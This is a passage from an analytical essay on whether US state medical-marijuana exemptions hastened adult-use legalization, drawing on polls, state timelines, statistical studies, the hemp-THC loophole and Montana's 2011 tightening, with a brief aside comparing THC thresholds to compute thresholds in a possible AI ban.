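The opposing theory is that an exemption protects the ban by satisfying voters who care about patients. In Pew's 2026 survey, 34% of adults in states that allow only medical use called their state's marijuana laws too strict, and 25% thought them about right. In states that prohibit the drug or allow only low-THC products, the figures were 40% and 22%. An exemption seems to leave people only slightly more content with the law, which is too small an effect to support the theory. But the states without exemptions are mostly conservative, and their residents might have been less bothered by strict laws to begin with. If so, the comparison understates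 how many people an exemption satisfies.

YouGov found that people who have used cannabis, or know someone who has, are more likely to favor legalizing it and to think it makes people's lives better. A medical exemption would presumably lead more people to learn that a relative or coworker uses cannabis. But people who already approve of cannabis are also more likely to have friends who use it and to hear about it when they do.

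### What the word "medical" does

*Has the “M” word been framed?* (Mikos and Kam, 2019) reports a survey experiment run in August 2017 with 1,600 American adults. Mikos and Kam randomly assigned each person to answer questions about "marijuana", "cannabis", "medical marijuana" or "medical cannabis". They mainly wanted to know whether "cannabis" sounded better than "marijuana", as many campaigners believe. Switching between those two words made no detectable difference to people's answers, but adding "medical" did.

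| Response | "Marijuana" | "Medical marijuana" |
|---|---|---|
| Supports legalization | 50.1% | 62.2% |
| Using it is morally acceptable | 43.8% | 58.6% |
| Using it is morally wrong | 27.2% | 15.3% |

People who read "medical marijuana" were also less likely to think that the drug was addictive, led to other drugs, harmed the user's health or impaired driving. The driving effect is the most interesting, since a patient who drives after smoking is presumably no safer than anyone else. The label alone appears to make the drug seem milder, though some people may have imagined a weaker product or a more careful user. The label did not reliably make people more willing to accept a shop in their neighborhood.

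This comes close to showing the attitude-altering slope that Volokh describes. But Mikos and Kam asked each person about only one term, so they could not see whether a more favorable view of medical marijuana carries over to recreational marijuana. To find out, researchers would have to tell a random half of their subjects about medical use and then ask everyone about recreational use. Thinking about cancer patients might make cannabis seem harmless, or it might make using it for fun seem frivolous.

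The experiment also suggests that polls can exaggerate support for the exemptions states actually passed. Only 62% of its respondents supported legalizing "medical marijuana", while CBS and Quinnipiac found 84% or more in favor when they asked about doctors' prescriptions. Mikos and Kam offered a "don't know" option, which explains some of the gap. But people are probably more willing to support a doctor treating a seriously ill patient than a medical program in general, and California's catch-all clause covered much more than serious illness.

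### Which patients and arguments appeared in the news

Adamczyk, Felson and Thomas think the media probably influenced attitudes more than anything else they examined, mainly because, they say, the news portrayal of marijuana began to change shortly before public opinion did. This timing is suggestive, but editors also follow their readers, and both may have been responding to the same events.

News coverage, like the campaigns, shifted from AIDS and cancer patients to people with epilepsy and PTSD. Lee Hannah counted *Washington Post* articles from 1995 to 2017 that linked medical marijuana to particular illnesses, and he and Mallinson published the results in The Monkey Cage, a political science blog. The later figures in the table cover the last five years of his count.

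| Condition | Articles, 1995–1999 | Articles, last five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 56 | 71 |
| HIV/AIDS | 73 | 31 |
| Epilepsy, opioid addiction or PTSD | 7 | 195 |

Epilepsy accounted for 83 of the 195 more recent articles, opioid addiction for 71 and PTSD for 41. Hannah found a similar pattern in the *New York Times*. He and Mallinson argue that stories about these newer patients reduce the drug's stigma. But the shift in coverage came too late to explain the first half of the rise in support. Half the public already favored legalization by 2011, and for most of the period before then, the familiar examples had been AIDS and cancer.

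People also cited the newer patients when arguing for more than a medical exemption. When John Boehner, a former Republican Speaker of the House, joined the board of a cannabis company, he said the federal government should take the drug off its schedules altogether so the country could do research, help veterans and reverse the opioid epidemic. He used these goals to argue for ending the federal ban, although a medical exemption would have served all of them.

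In his dissertation at the University of California, Irvine, *The Evolution of Marijuana Politics in the United States*, Vann (2019) analyzed a much larger set, 6,680 articles from 1990 to 2016. Most came from local, ethnic and community papers. He left the big national dailies out of his main sample and included their articles only if they named one of four advocacy groups, such as NORML. A computer program searched each article for word stems that stood for a type of argument.

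| Argument | What the program looked for | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Tax, revenue, dollar, money or similar | 2,316 | 35% |
| Politics | Words beginning "vot" or "politic" | 1,516 | 23% |
| Rights | Rights | 1,255 | 19% |
| Patients | Patient, or words beginning "medic" | 806 | 12% |
| Policing | Police or policing, together with Black or Latino | 126 | 2% |
| Liberties | Liberty or freedom | 84 | 1% |

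In 1990 the arguments were about equally common in newspapers. Articles about revenue and politics then grew much faster than the others. Articles about patients and rights increased more modestly, with peaks in 2010 and 2014, when several states voted on cannabis. If newspapers changed people's minds, they did so while writing more about taxes than about patients. Vann's figure for policing understates how common the criminal justice argument was, because it covers only the treatment of Black and Latino communities. He dropped a separate category for crime reduction after finding that its search terms mostly picked up reports of arrests.

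A second program classified the tone of each article by counting positive and negative words. It labeled 3,181 articles negative, 3,142 neutral and only 357 positive. Negative articles stayed below half of the total only after 2010, and from 2013 most articles were neutral, so coverage became less hostile but not favorable. In the articles that named no advocacy group, mentioning patients lowered the odds of a negative label by about a third, while mentioning revenue raised them by about 16%. The revenue result surprised Vann, who found that many of these articles criticized prohibition as a waste of money. The program counted such criticism as negative even though it favored legalization, so its labels don't reliably show which side an article helped.

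The contrast between medical and revenue arguments is also less sharp than Vann's categories imply. For example, he classified under revenue a 2013 *Colorado Springs Independent* story about a proposed stadium that would bring the city more than $275,000 a year in new sales tax. For comparison, the reporter mentioned that medical marijuana had brought in $1.1 million the year before. Readers could see how much money legal cannabis brought their city because the medical exemption had already created a market to tax.

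## Comparisons across states: did exemptions bring legalization sooner?

National polls track only one country, so they cannot show how opinion would have changed if no state had exempted patients. States passed their exemptions in different years, and some never passed one, so researchers can check whether early adopters legalized adult use sooner than similar states that waited, though similar states are hard to find.

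### Twenty-four states to none

Ballotpedia's *History of marijuana ballot measures and laws* lists the year each of the 24 adult-use states legalized, and all of them already had a medical exemption. Virginia came closest to being an exception. It passed a law on cannabis oils for epilepsy in 2015, but had a working medical program only by 2020, and it legalized adult use in 2021. Arizona voters passed a medical law in 1996, on the same day as California's, but the state had no usable exemption until 2010. *The Political Economy of Medical Marijuana* (Elsea, 2014) explains that the 1996 law never worked because it required a doctor to prescribe cannabis, which pharmacists could not legally supply.

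By the Marijuana Policy Project's count, 24 of the 41 states with a medical exemption have legalized adult use, and none of the nine states without one has. If 24 states were chosen at random, the chance of missing all nine would be about 1 in 800. That rules out luck, but the main rival to the wedge claim is a common cause, which would produce the same pattern. Most of the nine are conservative states, such as Idaho, Tennessee and South Carolina, which have not yet accepted even a medical exemption, the more popular of the two reforms.

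South Dakota nearly broke the pattern in November 2020, when its voters approved a medical exemption with 70% of the vote and an adult-use amendment with 54% on the same ballot. No exemption had been in force, so living under one in their own state cannot have made South Dakotans more tolerant of cannabis. The state's supreme court struck down the adult-use amendment the next year because it dealt with more than one subject.

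### Shorter and shorter lags

The dates of the laws are more informative than their order alone. Rockefeller Institute's *In the Weeds* lists the eight states that exempted patients between 1996 and 2000, excluding Arizona, whose law was unusable. Seven of them have since legalized adult use.

| State | Medical exemption | Adult-use legalization | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 2000 | 2012 | 12 |
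| Washington | 1998 | 2012 | 14 |
| Alaska | 1998 | 2014 | 16 |
| Oregon | 1998 | 2014 | 16 |
| Nevada | 2000 | 2016 | 16 |
| Maine | 1999 | 2016 | 17 |
| California | 1996 | 2016 | 20 |
| Hawaii | 2000 | None | 26 so far |

Nevada's voters first approved their exemption in 1998, but a constitutional amendment there must pass two statewide votes, so the table uses the date of the second. The average lag for the seven states is just under 16 years.

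States with later patient exemptions took much less time to legalize fully. Massachusetts took four years (2012 to 2016), Illinois took six (2013 to 2019), and Virginia took one, counting from 2020. The next table groups all 41 states by the date of their exemption.

| Exemption passed | States | Legalized adult use since | Average lag | Average year of legalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 8 | 7 | 16 years | 2014 |
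| 2004–2008 | 5 | 5 | 14 years | 2020 |
| 2010–2014 | 10 | 9 | 8 years | 2021 |
| 2015–2020 | 12 | 3 | 4 years | 2022 |
| 2021–2026 | 6 | 0 | None yet | None yet |

The average lag fell partly because later states have had less time to legalize. A state that exempted patients in 2018 cannot have a lag of 16 years by 2026, so the average for the fourth group includes only states that legalized quickly. But this hardly affects the states that passed exemptions from 2010 to 2014, since nine of the ten have already legalized. Their average lag was half that of the first group, so lags did get shorter.

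The 24 states that have legalized adult use passed their medical exemptions over 24 years, from 1996 to 2020, but all legalized within 11 years, from 2012 to 2023. Legalization therefore did not follow exemption by a fixed interval. If every state had waited about 16 years, Massachusetts would have legalized in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. In a straight-line fit to the states' dates, each ten-year delay in the exemption goes with legalization about four years later. The fit leaves out states that passed exemptions late and have not yet legalized, and including them would make the link look stronger. But the link would exist even if exemptions had no effect, because states more tolerant of cannabis would tend to pass both laws early.

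The bunching points to a cause that affected the whole country in the 2010s, most obviously the national rise in support for legalization, along with the example of Colorado and Washington. The wedge claim could still be true, because the early exemptions may have contributed to this national change through the channels that cross state borders. But the shrinking lags are evidence against the idea that voters must live with their own state's exemption for a long time before they will accept adult use.

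Early defeats also suggest that the calendar year mattered more than the age of the exemption. Vann lists adult-use initiatives that failed in Alaska in 2000 and 2004, in Nevada in 2002 and 2006, and in Colorado in 2006, when those states' exemptions were between two and six years old. Massachusetts voters approved adult use in 2016 and Missouri voters in 2022, both when their state's exemption was four years old. *The Grassroots of Grass* (2020), which examined 32 medical and adult-use initiatives from 2004 to 2016, likewise found that the results were most closely associated with time and voter turnout, and less so with campaign money.

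### Neighbors with different dates

The six New England states adopted their exemptions at different times, from 1999 to 2013, but are close together and fairly similar politically, so comparing them roughly controls for location and politics.

| State | Medical exemption | Adult-use legalization | Voters can propose laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | 1999 | 2016 | Yes |
| Vermont | 2004 | 2018 | No |
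| Rhode Island | 2006 | 2022 | No |
| Connecticut | 2012 | 2021 | No |
| Massachusetts | 2012 | 2016 | Yes |
| New Hampshire | 2013 | None | No |

Maine exempted patients 13 years before Massachusetts did, and voters in both states legalized adult use on the same day. Rhode Island exempted patients six years before Massachusetts and legalized six years after it. In these six states, the date of the exemption is a poor predictor of when a state legalized. Access to the ballot initiative is a better predictor, since the two states that have it, Maine and Massachusetts, legalized first. Six states are too few to prove much, and comparing them cannot show whether Maine's exemption led its neighbors to legalize sooner.

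The initiative also helps to explain why Hawaii has not legalized adult use. According to Elsea, Hawaii's medical exemption in 2000 was the first to come from a legislature. Hawaii has no statewide initiative, so supporters of adult use have to persuade the legislature again. Of the 23 states that exempted patients by 2014, only Hawaii and New Hampshire have not legalized adult use, and neither lets voters propose laws. The seven other states that exempted patients early all have the initiative. Until Vermont's legislature acted in 2018, every state that legalized adult use had done so by initiative.

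A state's initiative process, like public opinion, may therefore have helped bring about both medical exemptions and full legalization, even if medical campaigns also taught reformers how to use the process, as Kilmer and MacCoun argue.

### What the event-history studies tested

Political scientists have tried to separate these influences with event-history analysis. They follow each state year by year until it passes a law, and estimate what made passage more likely in a given year. In principle, they can include a state's earlier medical law in the model alongside its politics, religion and public opinion, and see whether the medical law still made legalization more likely.

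Simply comparing states with and without an exemption doesn't work, because no state without one has ever legalized adult use. The best-fitting estimate of how much an exemption multiplies the chance of legalization is therefore infinite. Researchers need a measure that varies among the states with exemptions, such as how long ago each state passed its exemption.

Most of the studies examine why states adopted medical exemptions in the first place, not whether exemptions brought legalization sooner. Hannah and Mallinson examined this in *Defiant Innovation* (2018) and give their main estimates, for 1996 to 2014, in *Uncooperative federal government has led to innovation on marijuana policy* (2017). A state one standard deviation more liberal than another had 145% higher odds of adopting a medical law. If the less liberal state had a 4% chance in some year, the more liberal one would have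 had about 9%. States that allow ballot initiatives were three times as likely to adopt a medical law. Evangelical states were less likely to, although the reported "130 percent decrease" in the odds cannot be literally right, since odds cannot fall by more than 100%. Budget problems and the number of potential patients made no difference.

These results support the common-cause explanation indirectly. The states that exempted patients early tended to be liberal, less evangelical and able to hold initiatives, and such states would probably have legalized adult use early even without exemptions. Rugeley, Frendreis and Tatalovich (2021), in *Direct democracy, policy diffusion, and medicalized marijuana*, add that the initiative matters most when something is blocking the legislature. They also argue that voters had to pass the first medical laws before other states would copy them in the same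 way. Elsea tested whether police interests delayed medical laws and found no effect of police unionization or of the share of seized property that police could keep.

Vann tested the wedge claim more directly. He followed 49 states from 1990 to 2016, excluding Alaska because its data were unreliable, and estimated how fast they legalized adult use. He measured each state's history with medical cannabis by the number of times it had been on the ballot. The table converts his coefficients into the factor by which one more medical initiative multiplied the yearly rate of legalization.

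| What the model took into account | Effect of one more medical initiative |
|---|---|
| Party control, Democratic vote, political competition, public opinion and neighboring states | 10 times |
| The same, plus favorable news articles | 14 times |
| The same, plus articles about revenue | 35 times |
| The same, plus population, education and race | About 2,300 times |

Vann concludes that reformers may need a "foot-in-the-door" approach, in which a first law creates a group of beneficiaries who support the next. This appears to be the best statistical evidence for the wedge claim, but the estimated effect grows from 10-fold to 2,300-fold when Vann adds control variables, which a real effect should not do. The likely reason is that the last model has 12 explanatory variables, while only seven states in the data legalized. With so few events, many different combinations of large coefficients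 will fit almost perfectly. In that model the coefficient is only 1.4 times its standard error, which would ordinarily mean no clear effect, yet Vann marks it as highly significant.

The measure gives zero to every state whose legislature passed the exemption, and it counts medical initiatives that failed, so it reflects how often a state's activists used the ballot more than whether patients had legal cannabis. All seven legalizations also came by initiative. A state without the initiative process could not have medical initiatives and, in this period, had little prospect of adult-use legalization. Vann did not control for whether a state had the process, so some of the association would have appeared even if medical campaigns had no influence.

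He also couldn't properly rule out public opinion as an explanation. His state figures come from national polls broken down by state, and they range from 0% to 100% in favor of legalization. Some of those figures must rest on a handful of people, since no state has ever been unanimous about cannabis.

*Morality versus Money*, a research poster by Turkomer and Crofoot, reports that an earlier medical law influenced adult-use adoption. It gives no estimate, so we can't tell how large the effect was or how they dealt with the fact that no state legalized without an exemption.

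The other models' results conflict on basic points. Turkomer and Crofoot found that states short of money were more likely to legalize adult use, while Valentine (2020), in *Marijuana Policy Diffusion In The United States*, found that states generally passed cannabis reforms when their finances were good. Valentine also found that both medical and adult-use laws spread within regions, but in Vann's models a state's neighbors had no effect on legalization or, in the last model, slowed it. Because these studies reach opposite results about the same fifty states, none of the estimates deserves much confidence.

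### States that look alike

Simpler studies compare the traits of states with different laws. *Social and Political Factors Associated With State-Level Legalization of Cannabis* concludes that decriminalization, medical exemptions and adult-use legalization all spread across states in the same pattern. If the same kinds of states take each step, in much the same order, the earlier step may not have caused the later one.

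Marijuana Moment's *States With More Immigrants Are More Likely To Legalize Marijuana, Study Finds* gives some of that study's figures. Average approval of same-sex marriage was 44% in states that had legalized neither medical nor adult use, compared with 55% to 61% in the groups of states that had legalized one or both. Democrats controlled 77% of the legislatures in states that exempted patients early and 82% in adult-use states. Nine of the ten states that adopted medical laws after 2014 had Republican legislatures. The states that exempted patients late thus differ politically from those that did so early, which may explain why so few of the late ones have legalized adult use.

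Salehin and Pillai tried to classify states as having no legalization, medical only or both, using only the six social traits they had measured and no information about earlier laws. They classified 84% of the states correctly, including seven of the eight adult-use states. Guessing "medical only" every time would have been right for 50%. Their accuracy fell to 70% on states the method had not been fitted to. Even so, a few social traits can distinguish adult-use states from medical states fairly well, although the best predictor, teenage cannabis use, may be partly a result of the laws.

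### Where voters stopped at medical use

Since 2022, voters in five states with medical exemptions have rejected legalizing adult use. The percentages below come from Ballotpedia, except those for Florida's medical vote and South Dakota's 2020 adult-use vote, which come from the official results.

| State | Vote for medical use | Vote for adult use |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | 53% in 2016 | 44% in 2022 |
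| Florida | 71% in 2016 | 56% in 2024, with 60% required |
| North Dakota | 64% in 2016 | 45% in 2022 and 47% in 2024 |
| Oklahoma | 57% in 2018 | 38% in 2023 |
| South Dakota | 70% in 2020 | 54% in 2020 (struck down), 47% in 2022 and 44% in 2024 |

Florida's measure failed only because the state requires 60% of the vote for a constitutional amendment. Most of the states that legalized by initiative required only a simple majority, and several of them passed their laws with less than 56%. Supporters in Florida spent nearly $154 million, most of it from Trulieve, the state's largest medical cannabis company, while opponents spent about $34 million. This is evidence against the theory that exempted suppliers will protect the ban.

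The other four states are better evidence that an exemption can leave a ban standing. In each, a majority wanted patients to have cannabis, but a majority, at least in the latest vote, opposed legalizing it for everyone else. Voters who supported only medical use decided both questions, like the medical-only group in Volokh's example. In Oklahoma, support was 19 points lower in the adult-use vote than in the medical vote, even though anyone with a willing doctor could already buy the drug. The adult-use vote was held at a special election in March with low turnout, but the 24-point margin of defeat is too large for low turnout to explain entirely.

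South Dakota's record could support the theory that exemptions protect bans. Adult-use legalization won 54% of the vote in 2020, before any exemption was in force, and support fell ten points over the next four years. Some South Dakotans may have voted for adult use in 2020 to help patients, then found that the medical program already did. But campaign spending also changed. Supporters outspent opponents by about nine to one in 2020, opponents spent nearly three times as much as supporters in 2022, and supporters led by about three to one in 2024. Turnout was also lower in 2022, a year without a presidential election. In North Dakota, where the exemption was older, support rose slightly between 2022 and 2024.

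Defenders of the wedge claim can fairly reply that the exemptions in these states were only two to eight years old, and that voters in Alaska, Colorado and Nevada also rejected legalization before approving it. But party politics predicts the results at least as well. By Ballotpedia's tally, states that had voted Democratic in the three preceding presidential elections approved eight of nine adult-use measures. States that had voted Republican in all three approved four of 13, including South Dakota's amendment. All nine rejections in the Republican states came where patients already had an exemption.

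### The November 2026 elections

Massachusetts voters rejected Question 8, which would have returned the state to a medical-only market. With more than 80% of the vote counted, the measure was losing by about three to one, according to NORML's *Massachusetts Overwhelmingly Rejects Marijuana Legalization Repeal Measure* (2026). Only 54% had voted to legalize in 2016. The two questions were different, and some people who opposed legalization may not have wanted to close licensed shops. Still, the result suggests that a decade of legal adult use, with shops open for about eight of those years, won over many former opponents, which is the kind of effect the wedge claim attributes to medical exemptions. It also suggests that voters may not be willing to return to a medical-only system, even if it was once popular.

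Idaho has no medical exemption. HJR 4 would have amended the state constitution so that only the legislature could legalize cannabis and other psychoactive drugs. Law360 reported that voters defeated it. They may have wanted to protect their right to propose laws rather than to support cannabis, but the result means that people in one of the strictest states can still try to legalize cannabis by initiative.

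The elections may also lead to a better test of whether a state needs an exemption first. NORML's *Election Results Raise Hopes for State Marijuana Policy Reforms* (2026) reports that Democrats won control of Wisconsin's legislature and that the incoming governor, David Crowley, has endorsed "full legalization". Wisconsin has almost no legal access for patients, because Republican leaders had blocked earlier reforms. Iowa allows only low-THC products, and its governor-elect, Rob Sand, wants to regulate cannabis like alcohol. All 24 states that have legalized adult use passed a full medical exemption first. If Wisconsin or Iowa legalizes without one, that would show that a state can skip the step, though its voters have now had thirty years to watch other states' medical programs. If Wisconsin has the votes for full legalization but passes a medical law first, the reason may only be that lawmakers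 prefer to move in stages.

### A check on other countries

Other countries show that a medical exemption is neither necessary for legalization nor enough to bring it about quickly. Canada set up a medical program in 2001, after a court ruled that a ban without a medical exemption violated patients' rights, and legalized adult use in 2018. Germany let doctors prescribe cannabis from 2017 and in 2024 legalized possession, home growing and non-profit growers' clubs for adults, but not ordinary shops. Uruguay had no medical program when it legalized adult use in 2013, in the same law that provided for medical use, and polls at the time found that most Uruguayans opposed the change. The United Kingdom has let specialist doctors prescribe cannabis since 2018 and still bans all other use. Thailand loosened its rules well beyond medicine, then tightened them again. These few countries cannot settle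 whether exemptions brought legalization sooner in American states, especially since Canadians and Germans could watch what happened in Colorado.

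## Narrower exemptions and later attempts to tighten them

The exemptions in California, Colorado and Oklahoma were purpose-based. They let patients have the same plant that the ban denied to everyone else, so whether a sale was legal depended on how the buyer meant to use it. Legislators have also tried product-based exemptions, which allow only a different, supposedly safer product that a laboratory can identify. A few governments have tried to shrink a purpose-based exemption after it grew. If an exemption's design affects whether a ban survives, these cases should turn out differently from California's.

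### Drugs that doctors can prescribe

The narrowest exemptions are for ordinary medicines. In 1985 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved dronabinol, a synthetic form of THC sold as Marinol, to treat nausea from chemotherapy, and in 1992 to treat weight loss in people with AIDS. THC itself stayed in Schedule I. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) made an exception only for FDA-approved products containing synthetic dronabinol in sesame oil inside a soft gelatin capsule. It put the capsules in Schedule II, then moved them to Schedule III in 1999 after finding little sign that people abused or resold them.

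A product-based exemption is easy to keep narrow when few people who don't qualify for it want the product. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for illnesses its label does not mention, so dronabinol could in principle have spread as widely as cannabis did under California's catch-all clause. It did not, because pharmacies kept records, no shop depended on selling it, and people who wanted to get high preferred cannabis, which works faster.

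Many patients also preferred cannabis to Marinol capsules. Someone who is vomiting may not keep a capsule down, and a swallowed dose can take an hour to work. A smoker feels the effect within minutes and can stop once the nausea passes. In 1992, when federal officials stopped admitting new patients to the program that supplied Robert Randall with cannabis, they recommended Marinol to patients. But four years later, AIDS patients were at the center of the campaign for Proposition 215. An approved drug can remove patients' needs from the debate over a ban only if it gives them most of what they want from the banned drug.

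The FDA approved Epidiolex in 2018 for two severe forms of childhood epilepsy. It is a purified form of cannabidiol (CBD), a compound in cannabis that does not intoxicate. Orrin Devinsky and colleagues had tested it on 120 children and young adults with Dravet syndrome, one of the two forms. The median number of convulsive seizures a month fell from 12.4 to 5.9 in the group that took the drug, and from 14.9 to 14.1 in the placebo group. The DEA first put Epidiolex in Schedule V, the least restrictive schedule, on condition that it contained no more than 0.1% THC, and removed it from the schedules in 2020.

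There is little sign that either drug moved the public toward legalization. Support in Gallup's polls rose by only two points from 1985 to 1995, though dronabinol was on the market throughout. Patients got it from a pharmacist and took it at home, and most voters had probably never heard of it.

### Low-THC laws

Parents of children with epilepsy were using CBD oils before Epidiolex became available. In 2013 a CNN documentary featured Charlotte Figi, a Colorado girl whose seizures had fallen sharply after her parents gave her an oil rich in CBD. Over the next two years 16 states legalized such oils, usually for epilepsy alone, and kept the rest of their cannabis bans.

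Ten of the 16 states that passed these narrow laws have since adopted a full medical exemption, and Missouri and Virginia have gone on to legalize adult use. Comparison with states that passed no low-THC law weakens the case that the narrow laws were a slippery slope. Of the 27 states that had no full medical exemption at the end of 2014, 11 passed no low-THC law in 2014 or 2015.

| Position in late 2026 | 16 states with a low-THC law by 2015 | 11 states without one |
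|---|---|---|
| Full medical exemption | 10 | 8 |
| Adult-use legalization as well | 2 | 1 |
| No full exemption | 6 | 3 |

States that never passed a low-THC law went on to adopt a full exemption slightly more often than states that did. The groups are too small for the difference to mean much, and legislators may have chosen low-THC laws where resistance to broader ones was strongest. But the comparison doesn't support the idea that a low-THC law makes a full exemption more likely. The ballot initiative is again a better predictor. Of the six states that stopped at low-THC products, only Wyoming lets voters propose laws, and its requirements are among the hardest to meet.

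Texas has no statewide initiative either, and its exemption grew anyway. The legislature widened it three times in ten years.

| Year of law | Who qualified | Limit on THC |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | People with epilepsy that drugs had failed to control, if two specialists agreed | 0.5% by weight, with at least 10% CBD |
| 2019 | Added other seizure disorders, multiple sclerosis, spasticity, autism, terminal cancer and several neurological diseases | 0.5%, with no minimum for CBD |
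| 2021 | Added all cancers and PTSD | 1% |
| 2025 | Added chronic pain, traumatic brain injury, Crohn's disease and people in hospice care | 10 milligrams per dose and 1 gram per package |

The FDA approved Epidiolex between the first and second of these laws, so by the time the second passed, the children Texas had made its exemption for could get a tested drug from a pharmacy. Legislators still did not conclude that the exemption had served its purpose. By 2019 other patients had asked to be included, three companies held licenses to supply them, and it was hard to explain why a child with seizures could have the oil but a child with autism could not.

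The THC limit was also weaker than it looked, because it was a percentage of weight and so allowed more THC in a heavier edible. A standard edible serving in Colorado's adult-use shops contains 10 milligrams of THC. A 0.5% limit allows that much in a 2-gram gummy, and a 1% limit allows 40 milligrams in a 4-gram gummy. The 2025 law replaced the percentage with a limit per dose, which is stricter for heavy gummies, but it also allowed vaporizers and packages containing a hundred standard servings. It also made chronic pain, which nearly all of Colorado's registered patients had reported, a qualifying condition.

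In ten years, Texas turned a product-based exemption for one illness into something close to an ordinary medical program, and official counts of full exemptions now include it. Rowe (2026) reports in *DEA begins issuing federal registrations to Texas medical marijuana dispensaries* that Texas dispensaries were among the medical cannabis shops the DEA began registering in October 2026. The ban on everyone else has not changed, and a Texan who possesses up to two ounces without a doctor's approval can still go to jail for 180 days. Texas is good evidence that even a very narrow exemption can widen, but it has so far provided no evidence that widening leads to repeal.

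### How the hemp threshold failed

In 2018 Congress exempted another product, this time for farmers. Senator Mitch McConnell wanted a new crop for Kentucky, and that year's farm bill removed hemp from the federal definition of marijuana. It defined hemp as cannabis with no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC, the main intoxicating form, by dry weight. The botanists Ernest Small and Arthur Cronquist had used the 0.3% figure in 1976 to divide cannabis plants into two subspecies, and had admitted that it was arbitrary. They had no reason to consider whether a sweet or a drink that met the limit could make someone high.

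One weakness of the farm bill was that it limited only delta-9 THC and, as JD Supra's *The 2026 Extensions Act and Hemp* explains, did not address other forms such as delta-8 and delta-10. Chemists can turn CBD from legal hemp into delta-8 THC, which is somewhat milder than delta-9 but still intoxicating. The bill's definition of hemp included extracts and derivatives, so sellers argued that delta-8 products were legal hemp. In 2022 a federal appeals court agreed, and added that if Congress had created a loophole by mistake, Congress would have to fix it.

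A simpler method was to sell the flower itself. Raw cannabis contains little delta-9 THC. Most of its THC is in the form of THCA, an acid that turns into delta-9 when someone lights it. The acid loses some weight in the change, so each gram yields about 0.877 grams of delta-9. A dried flower with 0.2% delta-9 and 20% THCA passes the 0.3% test, but its potential THC is 0.2 + 0.877 × 20, or about 17.7%, which is as strong as much of what licensed cannabis shops sell. The farm bill required tests on growers' crops to account for this conversion, but sellers maintained that the finished product had to meet only the delta-9 limit.

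The third method needed no chemistry, because 0.3% of a heavy product is a lot of THC. A 4-gram gummy can stay within the limit and still contain 12 milligrams of delta-9, more than a standard serving in Colorado. A can of soda weighs about 355 grams, so it could contain a gram.

The Congressional Research Service's *Change to Federal Definition of Hemp and Implications for Federal Enforcement* reports that gummies, drinks and candies of these kinds spread across the country, some in packaging that resembled familiar snack brands. The FDA warned the public and wrote to some sellers, but many of the products stayed on the market. Texas adopted the federal definition in 2019, and by 2025 it had more than 8,000 registered hemp sellers. Any adult there could buy an intoxicating gummy without seeing a doctor, while a cancer patient who wanted medical cannabis had to find one of a few licensed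 dispensaries. The Texas legislature voted in 2025 to ban hemp THC, but Governor Greg Abbott vetoed the bill.

Congress corrected the definition of hemp in a November 2025 spending law. The definition now counts total THC, including THCA, toward the 0.3% limit and excludes synthetic cannabinoids even when they are made from legal hemp, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains. Each container of a finished product may hold no more than 0.4 milligrams in total of THC and any other cannabinoids that have similar effects or are marketed as having them. Under the old rule, a packet of ten 4-gram gummies could hold 120 milligrams of delta-9, 300 times the new limit. The reference to similar effects matters as much as the number, because it should cover new substitutes. The drafters had learned that the share of one molecule in a product was a poor proxy for how intoxicating it was, and thresholds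 of computing power could present the same difficulty in an AI ban.

McConnell supported the correction, and the Senate voted 76 to 24 against an attempt by Kentucky's other senator, Rand Paul, to remove it. Enforcing it has been harder. The new definition was due to take effect on November 12, 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Statutory Definition of Hemp and Implications for Agricultural Policy* (2026) reports that Congress postponed parts of it until December 11. Products with cannabinoids that the plant cannot make still lost their legal status on the original date, according to *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban* (Hasse, 2026). Government funding also runs out on December 11, so the hemp industry has a chance to get relief from the ban added to a bill that Congress has to pass. *Can Congress meet deadline to avoid hemp restrictions?* (James, 2026) reports that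 a Kentucky lawmaker thought this might be the only route left. As of December 4, the deadline had not changed, but two senators, one from each party, had rewritten their bill to replace the ban with regulation, according to *Bipartisan Senators Revise Hemp Bill With New Regulations* (Angell, 2026).

Hemp became a way around the cannabis ban, although almost nobody had campaigned for it as one. The resulting trade gained defenders, including the delivery company DoorDash, which Marijuana Moment reports has lobbied to keep hemp THC legal. This is the change in political power that Volokh describes, and it took only seven years. But the hemp industry is fighting to keep its own exemption, and it has less reason to want the cannabis ban repealed, because repeal would let licensed cannabis shops compete for the same customers.

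### Montana's attempt to shrink its exemption

Montana's medical exemption, which voters passed in 2004, stayed small for five years and then grew as fast as Colorado's. The state had about 4,000 registered patients in September 2009 and more than 30,000 by mid-2011, or about 3% of its population. Traveling clinics signed up patients in hotels and rented halls. The state's medical board fined a doctor who had seen about 150 people in one day.

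Montana's legislature voted in early 2011 to repeal the exemption. Governor Brian Schweitzer vetoed the repeal but let a strict substitute become law without his signature. The new law limited each supplier to three patients and barred suppliers from charging for cannabis. It also banned advertising, required patients claiming chronic pain to provide medical proof or a second doctor's opinion, and ordered a review of any doctor who certified more than 25 patients in a year.

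Cannabis suppliers sued at once, and a state judge blocked several provisions, including the ban on payment and the limit of three patients, before they took effect. The rules on proof of pain did take effect. By the end of 2012 the registry had fewer than 10,000 patients, a drop of more than two thirds. The rules probably do not account for the whole drop. Federal agents had raided cannabis businesses across the state in March 2011, and some patients may have let their cards lapse because their supplier had closed or they were afraid. Still, Colorado's registry recovered from a drop within about a year, while Montana's stayed small.

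Voters could have rejected the new law in November 2012, but 57% chose to keep it. Eight years earlier, 62% had approved medical cannabis, so some voters evidently wanted an exemption but not the one they had got. Similar voters elsewhere might support the kind of crackdown Volokh describes.

The lawsuit lasted almost five years. In February 2016 the Montana Supreme Court struck down the ban on payment but upheld most of the rest. When the limit of three patients took effect that August, most patients lost their legal supplier. In November 58% of voters approved an initiative that abolished the limit and added PTSD to the list of conditions. Four years later 57% approved adult-use legalization, on the same day that Donald Trump won the state by 16 points.

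If legal patients and shops weaken support for a ban, removing two thirds of the patients should have delayed repeal in Montana. It may have done so, since Montana took 16 years to go from exemption to legalization, as long as Rhode Island and longer than the three other states that passed exemptions between 2004 and 2008. But Montana was also the most conservative of the five, which could explain a delay even without the 2011 law. The tightening clearly failed to preserve the ban for long, and its severity may have contributed to its end. It left registered patients with nowhere to buy cannabis, which brought the most sympathetic users back into the debate, and the exemption that emerged in 2016 was more secure than the one legislators had tried to shrink.

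### Thailand's return to medical use

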